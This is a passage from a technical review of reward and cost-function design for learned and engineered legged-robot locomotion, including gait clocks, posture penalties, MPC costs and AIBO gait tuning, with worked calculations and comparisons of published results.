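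When trained on several gaits together, the policy often stuttered when commanded to hop instead of keeping its feet together. This didn't happen when it learned hopping alone. Siekmann and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the feet that applies only when the two feet's schedules match.

### Rewards from the symmetries of gaits

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Versatile Quadrupedal Gait Generation*, extended the clock to Bittle, a small hobby quadruped. They wanted to stop policies from relying on some legs and neglecting others, and built the reward around three symmetries:

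- Temporal symmetry means that the motion repeats with every stride. They enforced it with the same kind of force and speed penalties as on Cassie.
- Morphological symmetry means that legs with the same timing should move alike. The reward penalises differences between their joint angles.
- Time-reversal symmetry means that walking backwards should look like walking forwards in a film played in reverse. They ran the clock backwards for negative speed commands.

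In a trot, the second symmetry ties each hind leg to the diagonally opposite front leg, so a robot can't pull itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. In a bound, where the front legs move together and the hind legs move together, the symmetry ties each left leg only to the right leg beside it. Two hind legs that drag in the same way would satisfy it, and only the clock terms would penalise them. In a gallop, all four legs have different timing, so this symmetry imposes no constraint.

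As printed, the formula for this term lacks a minus sign in its exponent and would reward legs for moving differently. The legs synchronised as intended in the trained gaits, so the omission is probably a misprint.

Ding and colleagues trained each policy with fixed timing offsets between the legs, which determine the order in which the feet land, although they write that their approach needs no predefined footfall sequences. They also set the stride duration from the commanded speed, using a curve fitted to a simple spring model of a quadruped. Apart from random variation, the duration falls from 0.24 s at 0.1 m/s to 0.16 s at 0.5 m/s.

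In simulation, the policies learned to trot, bound, half-bound and gallop at up to 0.5 m/s, but the hardware test covered only bounding at 0.1 m/s. These results show that symmetry terms can produce a chosen gait but don't separate the effect of symmetry from that of the clock.

### Stairs and recovery

Prescribed timing may not suit the terrain. The humanoid training code from SJTU MVASL Robotics, for example, uses the time since the episode began to calculate which foot should be on the ground. If a foot catches on a stair, the clock keeps running, and the robot loses reward for taking extra time to lift the foot over.

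A single stumble loses little reward. Cassie's policy acts 40 times a second, so putting a foot down 0.1 s early reduces the gait reward by at most 1.6, which is less than the robot can earn in two perfect control steps. A fall that ends the episode would usually lose far more. Stairs are a harder case because the schedule may be wrong at every footfall.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*, compared three rewards on stairs. The basic reward contained velocity tracking and the usual penalties. Another version added gait terms for foot force, foot speed, foot placement and swing height. Their own method used the gait terms only on flat ground, recorded the resulting motion, and then trained on rough terrain with a learned reward for moving in a similar style. They tested the policies on a Go1 quadruped,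 with these success rates:

| Step height | Basic reward | With gait terms | With learned style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| 15 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the gait terms constrained the robot too tightly and kept it from exploring. In simulation, a six-legged robot trained with these terms also made little progress to harder terrain. But the percentages appear to come from five trials each, which would mean two successes on the 20 cm stairs with the basic reward and none with the gait terms. If the reward made no difference, both successes would still fall in the same group 44% of the time. The gap between five successes and none is much harder to explain by chance.

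The comparison also doesn't isolate timing. A swing-height target suited to flat ground could by itself stop a robot from clearing a 20 cm step. The gait terms were also weighted very heavily. With the printed weights, a quadruped earns 16 per time step for perfect foot timing and 1.8 for perfect velocity tracking. The same clock with a smaller weight might have done better.

The basic reward had its own problem. The six-legged robot climbed with an irregular gait, kept its body low and hardly used two of its legs. With the learned style, it kept its regular gait on stairs and adjusted how often it stepped. So the clock was still useful for producing good examples on flat ground, even though it seemed to get in the way on stairs. (A later section covers the copying of recorded motion.)

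Other robots have crossed difficult terrain with some of their gait timing set in advance. Siekmann and colleagues' Cassie ran down five stairs without seeing them, although it had trained in simulation on ground that sloped less than two degrees. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) reports that a quadruped without vision climbed a 67 cm step, nearly as high as its legs are long. Its designers chose the desired gait for each task, so this result supports prescribed gaits only where someone can retune them.

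The 2022 ANYmal controller gives each leg a built-in stepping cycle, but the policy can speed up or delay it, and the reward doesn't penalise landing off schedule. With its sensors covered, the robot hit the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) gives the policy more freedom. The policy first learns a set of movement skills, then switches between them by itself on stairs, hurdles, gaps and stepping stones.

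Some builders leave out the gait clock. Menlo did so for Asimov because the robot has a limited ankle range and different proportions from the robots that others had designed gait clocks for, and Menlo wanted the policy to find a gait that suited this hardware. Menlo doesn't compare the result with a clocked version, and it credits the successful transfer to the real robot more to accurate models of the motors and sensor delays than to the reward.

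## Why posture and style go unrewarded

A velocity command consists of three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. A humanoid has twenty or more joints, so it can produce the same trunk velocity in many different ways. The task is underdetermined, meaning that its reward doesn't single out one motion. *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) describes two ways for a quadruped to follow the same command on flat ground, either with its trunk close to the floor or with its trunk high and its feet stomping. The first can fit under an obstacle but can't climb stairs, and the reverse is true of the second.

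### Many gaits, nearly equal scores

Reward terms on the trunk and feet leave much of the robot's posture open. The positions and angles of the trunk and foot almost completely determine how a six-joint leg bends, but velocity tracking does not set the trunk's height, and a gait clock sets only when each foot is down. Neither term applies to the arms. The waist and arms of Unitree's G1 humanoid have 17 joints, which affect the reward mainly through balance and small effort penalties.

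Different gaits can earn similar rewards. Margolis and Agrawal trained one policy for the Go1 quadruped to trot, pronk, pace (move both legs on one side together) or bound on command. On flat ground, the four gaits earned 95%, 94%, 91% and 88% of the maximum reward for linear velocity, respectively. A second policy, free to use any gait, earned 96%.

The same holds for a humanoid's upper body. Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Style Matching*, trained the G1 once with an ordinary locomotion reward and once with extra terms for human-like posture and stepping. Both policies followed the speed command about equally well, so a velocity term would have rewarded them about equally. But the upper body's departure from recorded human walking, after correcting for differences in timing, was 2.41 with the ordinary reward and 0.31 with the extra terms. This measure favours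 the second policy because its training targets came from the same collection of recordings.

### What decides between them

When many gaits score almost equally, the starting pose can determine which one the robot learns. An untrained policy outputs values close to zero, which correspond to the default pose, and training explores random variations around that pose. Designers tend to choose a default pose with bent knees because it is stable. In *HuMam* (2025), for example, each training episode starts with the humanoid in a half-sitting posture that it can hold without support.

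Suppose the default pose bends the knees by 60 degrees, or about 1 rad, and the noise shifts each joint target by 0.1 rad on average. Straightening a knee then takes a shift about ten times the average, so the first successful steps will be crouched. The policy can straighten up later, but only if each small change raises the reward enough to stand out from the noise. *HuMam* doesn't test whether its starting pose shapes the gait, but in the earlier experiment with a muscle-driven humanoid, the starting posture strongly affected whether the robot walked like a human.

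The learning algorithm also affects the gait that a reward produces. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the G1 on the same reward with two algorithms. It walked naturally with PPO but moved its arms abruptly with FastTD3, which reuses past experience. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but they made the PPO policy walk too slowly. Seo and colleagues suggest that existing rewards suit PPO because designers tuned them for it, and that a policy's return may not capture how useful it is.

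Different algorithms can produce different gaits even when one gait earns clearly more reward. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), simulated runners trained with two algorithms that reuse experience covered about 100 m in 10 seconds. Runners trained with PPO took shorter strides and covered about 60 m in the same time. The faster gait earned clearly more reward, but PPO failed to find it.

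Chance can also determine which posture a policy learns. Margolis and Agrawal write that a policy without posture commands "will simply converge to one at random". Consistent with this, the mechanical power they measured at 1 m/s varied more for the unconstrained policy (35 ± 5 W) than for the commanded trot (24 ± 1 W).

### The price of a crouch

Small penalties could in principle settle the choice, but they are often too small. Consider a 35 kg biped that stands still with its weight on both legs. Its thighs are 0.3 m long and tilted 30 degrees forward, so each knee is 0.15 m in front of the hip. Each knee then has to supply

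$$\tau = \frac{mg}{2}\,\ell\sin\theta = \frac{35 \times 9.81}{2} \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 26 \text{ N·m}$$

With straight legs, the knee lies on the line between hip and ankle and needs almost no torque. Mechanical work is zero in both poses, so of the usual effort penalties only the one on squared torque differs between them. With a weight of 0.00001, it comes to only

$$0.00001 \times 2 \times 26^2 \approx 0.013$$

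per step, while perfect velocity tracking earns 1.

The calculation ignores motion and assumes massless legs, frictionless gears and a trunk balanced directly above the hips and ankles. When one leg carries the whole weight, its knee torque doubles to about 52 N·m and the penalty rises to 0.027, which is still small.

A crouch therefore needs only a slight advantage to offset its 0.013 penalty. With a tracking kernel of σ = 0.25, eliminating a speed error of 6 cm/s would be enough. So would avoiding about one fall every 150 seconds, if the policy runs at 50 Hz with a discount factor of 0.99 and a fall forfeits all future tracking reward.

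The leg's geometry shows the advantage of crouching. If the shin is also 0.3 m long, the hip is $0.6\cos\theta$ m above the ankle, and the crouch lowers it by 8 cm. The robot can use those 8 cm to reach a lower foothold or push its trunk upwards. Turning the knee slightly hardly changes the hip's height when the leg is straight, but at a tilt of 30 degrees it changes the height by 0.15 m per radian of knee rotation. The same 0.15 m is the lever arm that loads the knee, so this control over height requires more knee torque. Bent legs can also bend further when a foot lands early or hard, which softens the shock.

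Bipedal robots walked with bent knees before they used learned controllers. *Straight-Leg Walking Through Underconstrained Whole-Body Control* (2017) notes that nearly all of them walked almost squatting, although straight legs need far less torque. One reason was that many engineered controllers calculate how joint speeds produce foot speeds, and this calculation breaks down when the knee is straight. A learned policy doesn't need the calculation, but it also loses physical control over height when the knee is straight.

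Mechanical power can differ little between postures. Margolis and Agrawal commanded the same policy to trot at three trunk heights. At 1 m/s, the robot used 26 W with its trunk at 20 cm, 24 W at 30 cm and 23 W at 40 cm. Standing still took 9 W at the two lower heights and 10 W at the highest. These figures count only positive mechanical power in simulation, so they exclude the heat from holding a leg bent.

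Some rewards penalise a moderate load even less. In *FORGE*, Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026) express each leg torque as a share of the joint's maximum and penalise its sixth power, because they mainly want to avoid torques near the limit. A single joint at its maximum adds 1 to the penalty, while one at 20% adds 0.00006. This protects the motors from extreme loads, but the robot gets almost no extra reward for standing up straight.

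### Why designers leave features out

Since a height term could discourage the crouch directly, its absence needs another explanation. Some features are easy to see but hard to write as formulas. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, observe that learned motions often look too crouched, and add terms for straight knees and arm swing on the G1. An onlooker recognises a normal arm swing at once. Their formula for it is

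$$R = -L_z^2 - 0.4\,(L_{\mathrm{left},z} - L_{\mathrm{right},z})^2$$

where $L_z$ is the whole body's angular momentum about the vertical axis and the other two symbols are the contributions of the arms. Stepping twists the body about this axis, and arms that swing against the legs cancel the twist, so the first term encourages them to move. The second term is zero when the arms swing in opposite directions by the same amount, because their contributions are then equal. If both arms swing forward together, their contributions have opposite signs and the term penalises them.

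Even this formula doesn't fully define a natural arm swing. A robot could reduce the first penalty by twisting its waist and make the second zero by keeping its arms still.

The distance between the feet is also hard to capture with a simple reward. Margolis and Agrawal considered rewarding a constant distance between the left and right feet, but this would penalise a robot that has to move its feet sideways in a fast turn. They instead used the desired stance width, the step timing and the trunk's velocity to calculate where each foot should land.

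Rewards omit other features because nobody expected them to go wrong. The reward that gave the G1 a natural walk with PPO had penalties too weak to prevent abrupt arm movements with FastTD3. A designer who had seen only the PPO gait would have had no reason to strengthen those penalties.

The simulator also limits what a reward can include. A standard physics simulator computes positions, velocities and forces, but not sound, motor temperature, wear or how uneasy a bystander might feel near the robot. To penalise any of these, the designer has to model it or find a substitute that the simulator computes.

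In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) did both after problems appeared on their robot. They built an 89 cm, 15 kg walking version of Disney's snowman and rewarded it for copying an artist's animations. Its footsteps were harsh and loud, and the small motors in its neck often overheated under the heavy head.

To reduce the noise, the researchers penalised sudden changes in each foot's vertical velocity. On the real robot, this lowered the mean sound level by 13.5 dB, to about one twenty-second of the original sound power. The robot still followed the animation closely, though the penalty smoothed out details such as a small dip of the foot in mid-swing. They capped the penalty because the simulator can produce very large velocity changes at contact, so harder impacts beyond the cap add no further penalty.

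For the heat, they fitted a simple model to 20 minutes of measurements:

$$\dot T = -0.038\,(T - 43.9) + 0.377\,\tau^2$$

The first term describes cooling towards the temperature inside the costume, and the second describes heating by the motor current. In this model, a motor that holds a constant torque above about 1.9 N·m eventually exceeds the chosen limit of 80 °C.

The reward already included a penalty on squared torque, but with the published weights, a torque of 1.9 N·m subtracts only 0.0036, as much as a neck joint being half a degree away from the animation. The policy therefore gained almost no reward by relaxing the neck, and in a test with the head looking up, the motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds.

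The new term penalises the policy when a motor heats faster than a limit, which falls from about 3 °C per second at 70 °C to zero at 80 °C. The policy also receives the motor temperatures as inputs, so it can follow the animation accurately while the neck is cool and move the head to a less demanding angle when the neck is hot. In a one-hour run, the temperature settled at about 77 °C.

*Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) notes that research on learned locomotion has paid little attention to footstep noise. The researchers used a similar substitute for sound, training Sony's robot dog aibo with a penalty on how fast its feet hit the ground. This speed correlates strongly with the sound of real footsteps. They introduced the penalty gradually, after the robot had learned basic locomotion.

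### Staying close to a default pose

Designers who want a better posture without a formula for each joint usually penalise every departure from a default pose:

$$r_{\mathrm{pose}} = -w\sum_j \big(q_j - q_j^{\mathrm{default}}\big)^2$$

Penalizing deviation from a default pose keeps idle joints from drifting into odd positions. But the penalty depends only on the joint angles, so an arm that swings gently incurs the same penalty as one that flails through the same range. An arm that stays in the default pose incurs none. Unless balance or another reward term makes swinging worthwhile, the arms will hang stiffly at the robot's sides.

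The penalty at the hips favours short steps. A robot with 0.6 m legs that takes 0.5 m steps must swing each leg about 0.43 rad either side of vertical. Taking steps half as long and twice as often keeps its speed the same but cuts the average penalty to about a quarter. The penalty also discourages the wide sideways steps that prevent a fall, although a fall usually reduces the reward by much more.

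The default pose may be a crouch. If the 35 kg biped's default pose is the one in the calculation above, straightening both legs turns each knee by 1.05 rad and each hip and ankle by 0.52 rad, which gives a pose penalty of $3.3w$. Straight legs reduce the torque penalty by only 0.013, so the crouch earns more reward for any $w$ above 0.004, even if it has no other advantage.

A penalty can leave some room around the default pose. Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025), in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, add joint-position terms to make their quadruped's gait more natural. They use different targets for standing and moving, so the legs don't have to return to the standing pose in mid-stride. One of the terms has the form

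$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q - q^*\rVert^8}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

where $q^*$ is the target pose. If σ is 1, a deviation of 0.5 rad reduces the reward by only 0.004, while a deviation of 1 rad reduces it by 0.63. The joints can therefore move almost freely within a certain range.

Another solution is to give the arms a moving target. Ghansah and colleagues first train on a simplified model of the G1 whose limbs have no mass, so the hands have almost no effect on balance. They reward the hands for following a simple path that depends on the commanded forward speed. This term has a weight of 10, compared with 16 for tracking linear velocity. They then use the resulting motion as a reference for training on the full robot. A designer can also derive targets from recorded human motion or use an adversarial motion prior, which a later section covers.

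### Fewer terms, or a choice for the operator

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and use as few reward terms as possible. Their reward has fewer than ten, while humanoid rewards often have more than twenty. They trained policies for the G1 and Booster T1 humanoids in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, and the policies worked on the real robots. They write that they don't aim to enforce a particular style and that natural behaviour can emerge from simple rewards.

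Even if their list of reward terms is short, it still includes several preferences about style. It penalises departures from a default pose, keeps the feet parallel and uncrossed, and guides the height of each swinging foot. The training method adds another preference outside the reward by supplementing the robot's experience with mirrored copies, which encourages a symmetrical walk.

A short reward is easier to tune because it has fewer weights to adjust and the designer can test a change within minutes. But the learning curves for walking show only the reward for tracking linear velocity, which doesn't measure naturalness. The evidence for naturalness comes from watching the robots.

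Margolis and Agrawal trained a policy whose style can be changed while the robot walks. It receives eight extra commands: three for the relative timing of the feet and one each for step frequency, trunk height, trunk pitch, stance width and swing height. During training, the program draws these at random and rewards the robot for matching them. After training, an operator can change them with a remote control.

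The total reward is the velocity-tracking reward times a factor that shrinks as the robot departs from the commanded style or incurs other penalties. The total therefore never becomes negative, and a robot that doesn't track its command can't earn much by holding the right posture. The printed factor is $\exp(0.02\,r_{\mathrm{aux}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the sum of the penalties. With this factor, a trunk 10 cm too low would reduce the reward by only 0.004%. Dividing $r_{\mathrm{aux}}$ by 0.02 instead of multiplying would make the reduction about 10%, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

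The robot trained only on flat ground, but the operator could adapt it to other terrain with style commands. A high foot swing let it climb stairs and kerbs, and a low trunk let it crawl under a bar 22 cm above the floor. The researchers also tested it in simulation on randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high. The robot lasted 88% of the maximum time with a trot and 87% with a pace, compared with 83% for the policy without style commands. It lasted 82% with a pronk or a bound, so the commands helped only with a suitable gait.

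On flat ground, the policy without the extra commands tracked velocity better, especially when a command combined high speed with fast turning. The extra commands also require a person to choose their settings. Eight commands cover much of what matters in a quadruped's gait, but the G1's 17 upper-body joints would need more, or a rule that links the joints together.

### What people thought of three gaits

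Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation*, tested how much a biped gains from having reference joint motions to copy. They simulated a 1.62 m, 65 kg humanoid with 23 joints and computed reference walking motions for it by optimisation. They trained one policy only to copy these motions, a second with both copying and the usual task rewards and penalties, and a third without any reference.

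They then showed videos of the three gaits to 51 people, most of whom had never worked with walking robots, and asked them to rate how natural the motion looked and how well the legs and upper body moved together. They also pushed the robot while its commanded speed was zero, and measured its cost of transport at 0.5 m/s.

| | Imitation only | Mixed reward | No imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
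| Coordination, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Recovered from a straight push | 25% | 29% | 58% |
| Recovered from a twisting push | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Recovered from both at once | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| Cost of transport | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Without imitation, the robot moved jerkily and kept its centre of mass low, which put a large torque on its knees. Its reward penalised torque, tilt and vertical speed but had no term for height. The torque weight was 0.000008, so a knee torque of 100 N·m would have reduced the reward by 0.08 per step, while fully tracking speed and turning added 0.7. This gait used about 70% more energy than the mixed gait but recovered from the most pushes. The low stance may have helped, though the freedom to leave a reference motion could also explain the difference.

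The policy trained with the mixed reward was about as robust to twisting pushes as the policy without imitation, but it recovered half as often after straight pushes. Chaikovskaya and colleagues nonetheless favour the mixed reward and describe the two policies as close in robustness. They needed several attempts to find the mixture. When the imitation weight was lower, the robot quickly learned to collect the velocity reward and its imitation reward stopped rising, so the gait looked unnatural. When the weight was higher, the robot walked well on flat ground but couldn't adapt to pushes or uneven terrain.

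The ratings show a clear preference. The paper calls the printed values medians, but the median of 51 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so 3.6 is probably some kind of average. All three gaits were simulated because the real robot wasn't available.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of imitation either, because other reward weights also differ between the policies. For example, the penalty on changes in action was six times as heavy in the mixed reward as in the reward without imitation, and Chaikovskaya and colleagues report that this term strongly affected the walk. Some of the jerkiness that viewers disliked may therefore come from the weaker penalty.

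## Engineered controllers: cost functions and tuned gaits

Engineers who build a walking controller by hand also have to specify an objective, either as the cost in model predictive control (MPC) or as the score used to tune a parameterised gait. MPC chooses each short plan by minimising the cost under a model of the robot's physics. A parameterised gait is a fixed movement pattern with adjustable numbers, such as step length and body height, which a search tunes to improve the score. Jeon, Heim and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing the objective takes repeated attempts in MPC, just as it does in reinforcement learning. They add that a simple formula for the engineer's intent often produces unwanted behaviour, especially in reinforcement learning. Part of the difference probably comes from the structure that engineers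 build around the objective.

### A predictive-control cost

At every control step, an MPC controller measures the robot's state $x_0$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + V(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

where $u_k$ is the command at step $k$, $f$ is the physics model, $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $V$ estimates the cost of whatever follows the plan. The robot carries out only the first command and then plans again.

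Xing and colleagues list the weights of such a controller for the Go2 quadruped. The controller plans half a second ahead, in 25 steps of 0.02 s. Its cost function penalises deviations in the trunk's height, orientation and velocity, in the joints' angles and speeds, and in the path of each swinging foot. It also penalises joint torques and ground forces. The table shows the penalties these weights give for a few departures from the ideal motion, assuming that the cost squares each deviation and that the target torque is zero.

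| Departure | Cost per planning step |
|---|---|
| Trunk stands still under a command of 0.5 m/s | 500 |
| Foot stays on the floor at the top of its swing | 423 |
| Trunk is 10 cm too low | 100 |
| All twelve joints carry 5 N·m | 30 |
| All twelve joints are 0.5 rad from their reference angles | 0.3 |

The MPC cost penalises a 10 cm crouch a fifth as heavily as standing still. In the Lite3 reward, with σ = 0.25, the same crouch loses less than 2% as much reward as standing still. The MPC cost also penalises a dragged foot almost as heavily as a motionless trunk, because the designer specified a path for the foot and gave it a large weight. The joint angles have hardly any influence on the cost, but the positions of the trunk and foot largely determine them because a quadruped's leg has only three joints.

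The plan also has to respect physical limits. A foot slips if the horizontal force on it exceeds what friction can supply, so the planned forces should satisfy

$$\sqrt{f_x^2 + f_y^2} \le \mu f_z$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $f_z$ the vertical force. Xing and colleagues' solver adds penalties for breaking this limit and the limits on motor torque and joint speed.

A separate gait generator sets when each foot is on the ground. Here the gait is a trot at two strides per second. Each foot is on the ground for half the stride and rises 6.5 cm during its swing. *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (Zhang, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that conventional MPC fixes the contact sequence in advance because this makes the problem much easier to solve. If each of four feet could be up or down at each of 25 time steps, there would be $2^{100}$, or about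 $10^{30}$, possible sequences.

### What a fixed gait rules out

The fixed contact sequence schedules two steps a second for every foot, whatever the weights in the cost function, so the plan can't skip steps, keep one leg in the air or tap the feet rapidly, even if that would lower the cost. A learned policy has no such restriction. Zhang and colleagues trained policies for a simulated Mini Cheetah quadruped with and without a phase signal for each leg, which indicates whether the foot should be swinging or standing. The robot often walked on two or three legs and dragged the others or held them up, unless the policy both observed the signal and was rewarded for following it.

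Other faults remain possible because the cost function still trades effort against tracking. In the example above, walking 0.05 m/s too slowly adds 5 to the cost, but this is offset if the slower speed reduces every torque by about 9%. A squared error is flat near zero, like the top of the tracking kernel, so small shortfalls in speed add little to the cost.

The cost also can't correct a bad choice of swing path. If a step is 10 cm high and the swing path rises only 6.5 cm, a heavy weight on tracking that path favours hitting the step. A cost that covered only the trunk and the ground forces would constrain the swinging legs too little, because they could move in any way that didn't disturb the trunk.

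At 0.5 m/s, a half-second plan covers only 25 cm, so a stair half a metre ahead can't affect it unless the final term $V$ accounts for the stair. The same is true of costs that build up slowly, such as motor heat. Learned controllers commonly use discount factors that still give weight to rewards several seconds away.

A fixed gait sequence limits even a well-designed cost function. Fu and colleagues' A1 robot changed gait with speed, but a controller with a fixed trot can't, however well the designer chooses its energy weight. The energy lost this way may be small, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found only inconsequential energy differences between gaits on robots. But at low speed the A1 used far less energy than an MPC controller with the same gait, which suggests that preset details such as the swing path can also increase energy use.

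### The AIBO: tuning for speed alone

In the early 2000s, robot football teams commonly used Sony's robot dog AIBO and competed to make it faster. Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, started from a trot in which each foot follows a half-ellipse. Twelve numbers define the gait, including the size and position of the ellipses, the height of the front and rear of the body, and the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Kohl and Stone scored each gait only on its forward speed.

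Their search ran on three real robots, which timed themselves as they walked between landmarks. In each round it tried 15 variations of the current gait, with every parameter randomly raised by a small amount, lowered by the same amount or left alone. For each parameter $n$, it then compared the average speeds of the three groups. If leaving the parameter alone gave the best average, the parameter stayed as it was. Otherwise it moved in proportion to

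$$A_n = \mathrm{Avg}_{+\epsilon,n} - \mathrm{Avg}_{-\epsilon,n}$$

after the search had scaled the whole set of changes to a fixed size.

After 23 rounds and about three hours, the AIBO trotted at 291 mm/s. The best earlier hand-tuned gait reached 254 mm/s, and the best learned one reached 270 mm/s. Kohl and Stone had assumed that an ideal trot keeps two feet on the ground at all times, but the search reduced the time each foot spends on the ground from 50% of the stride to 43%. The feet move in two alternating pairs, so the commanded motion has all four in the air for 14% of the stride.

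The result was still a recognisable trot, because the parameters could describe little else, but they did allow harmful motions. When Kohl and Stone started the search from random parameters, the robots often moved violently and broke down. The search worked best when it started from a rough gait tuned by hand. Starting from a finely tuned gait led to only 260 mm/s, because the search first had to escape a local optimum.

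Speed was also an incomplete goal for a football-playing robot. On a later AIBO model, Saggar, D'Silva and colleagues (2007), in *Autonomous Learning of Stable Quadruped Locomotion*, found that gaits tuned only for speed shook the camera in the robot's head, which made it harder to recognise objects. They replaced the score with

$$F = 1 - (W_t M_t + W_a M_a + W_d M_d + W_\theta M_\theta)$$

where $M_t$ is the time taken to walk between two landmarks, $M_a$ the variation in the accelerometer readings, and $M_d$ and $M_\theta$ the landmark's displacement and tilt in the camera image. All four are normalised and the weights add up to 1.

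The new gait reached 259 mm/s, compared with 340 mm/s for the gait tuned for speed alone, but the share of objects that the robot recognised correctly rose from 0.33 to 0.46, and the rate of false detections fell from 0.052 to 0.028. The search also changed the trot so that each foot was meant to spend 62% of the stride on the ground, compared with 27% in the fast gait. Saggar and colleagues also let the search tune head movements to compensate for the shaking, but this version was slower and no steadier.

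In a more extreme and often retold case, a search for gaits with minimal foot contact on the six-legged robot used by Cully and colleagues (2015) reportedly found one in which the robot walked on its elbows. If the account is accurate, the measure counted only the feet, so touching the ground with another part of the leg was not penalized.

### A biped with nine objectives

In *Optimizing Walking Controllers*, Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann (2009) tuned a controller for simulated human figures without copying recorded motion. Wang's doctoral thesis (2010) describes the method in detail. The controller cycles through four phases of a stride. In each phase, a spring-and-damper controller like the Lite3's pulls every joint towards a target angle. To tune the controller, a search adjusts 184 numbers, including the target angles, spring stiffnesses and starting pose, and scores each candidate on ten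 seconds of walking. Controllers tuned on only two seconds of walking often failed soon after that point.

The score is a weighted sum of nine terms. Many of them use a squared penalty with a tolerance:

$$Q(d;\epsilon) = \begin{cases} d^2 & \text{if } |d| > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wang found ordinary squared penalties very hard to weight because the search could keep making imperceptible refinements to the speed while ignoring energy. With a tolerance of 0.025 m/s, speeds within that distance of the target incur no penalty, so the search can work on reducing effort. The penalty jumps at the edge of the tolerance. With the published weights and a 70 kg body, leaving the tolerance saves enough effort to offset the jump only if the sum of squared torques falls by at least 6,250 (N·m)² on average, equivalent to eliminating a constant 79 N·m torque at one joint.

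Wang then left out terms one at a time:

| Term left out | Resulting motion |
|---|---|
| Human-like division of effort between hip, knee and ankle | walks in a half-crouch |
| Low turning torque about the vertical axis | arms swing with the wrong legs, and the walk soon becomes unstable |
| Steady head | jerky upper body |
| Low joint torque | jerky arms |
| Firm footing before push-off | feet land and roll abruptly |

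The half-crouch appeared even though the score penalised squared torque. The knees accounted for 21% of the total squared torque, compared with 5% when the missing term was restored and 4% in the human data that Wang used as a target. A general effort penalty was therefore not enough to straighten the legs, as was also the case for the learned controllers with small torque weights. The fixed four-phase cycle didn't prevent the crouch either, because it sets the order of events and leaves the joint angles to the search. These figures come from individual optimisations, and the search has many local optima, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

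The style also depended on the test conditions during the search. Wang tuned more controllers with a similar score, using tests that pushed the figure in random directions. With pushes of 200 N it leaned forward slightly, and with 400 N it walked with its upper body almost parallel to the ground. The score had a term for keeping the head steady but none for the lean of the trunk, so a controller could score well with this posture if it reduced falls.

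The knee's motion changes abruptly about two thirds of the way through the stride, when the controller switches phases and the target angles jump. Reweighting the score alone would probably not remove this jump, because it is built into the controller. Wang suggests blending the targets between phases. The simulation used a friction coefficient of 10, far above realistic values, to stop the feet slipping sideways at push-off, so the gaits might not work on a real robot.

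### Using a controller to steer a learner

Xing and colleagues designed MPC-Injection to keep the desirable behavior of an engineered controller without its fixed structure. In their experiment, described earlier, recorded controller motion made up a quarter of the training data and the velocity reward stayed the same.

The method needs an off-policy algorithm, which stores past experience in a memory and learns from random samples of it. A critic network learns to predict the return of each action, and an actor network learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highest in the sampled situations. A walker that scoots early in training fills the memory with situations on the ground, so the actor trains on little else. The recorded motion adds upright situations. The actor still optimizes its own actions rather than copying the recorded commands.

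When the proportion was 25%, all five walker runs with each of two learning algorithms produced an upright gait. At 50% and 75%, the walker still earned high returns but jumped and fell, probably because too much of the training dealt with situations it couldn't yet reach by itself.

On the Go2, Xing and colleagues compared their two-term reward, for velocity tracking and forward progress, with a shaped reward of 21 terms. The shaped reward adds terms for posture, trunk height, air time, foot clearance, slip and landing force, among others, and prescribes a trot timed by a clock. A third policy learned from the same MPC recordings through an adversarial motion prior (AMP), a learned style reward.

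| | Two terms with MPC-Injection | AMP on the same recordings | 21 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speed error at 0.5 m/s, in simulation | 0.067 m/s | 0.071 m/s | 0.091 m/s |
| Average torque, in simulation | lowest | higher | higher |
| Gait on the real robot | stable trot | shuffled its feet | stable, with hard footfalls |

The short reward did at least as well as the long one on these measures. Neither reward has a torque term, but the MPC cost does, and the policy seems to have learned to use less torque from the recorded motion. The speed errors are close, however, and the hardware trials were qualitative. All three policies used the same filter to remove rapid changes in the commands, so the trials can't show how smooth each policy is by itself.

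Xing and colleagues didn't report push tests for the 21-term policy. In simulation, the injected policy recovered from sideways pushes of 1.0 m/s in 12 of 20 trials, and the AMP policy recovered in 15.

Under the same reward, the Go2 learned to bound instead of trot when the injected recordings showed bounding. It completed a barrel roll with recordings of one, but failed without them.

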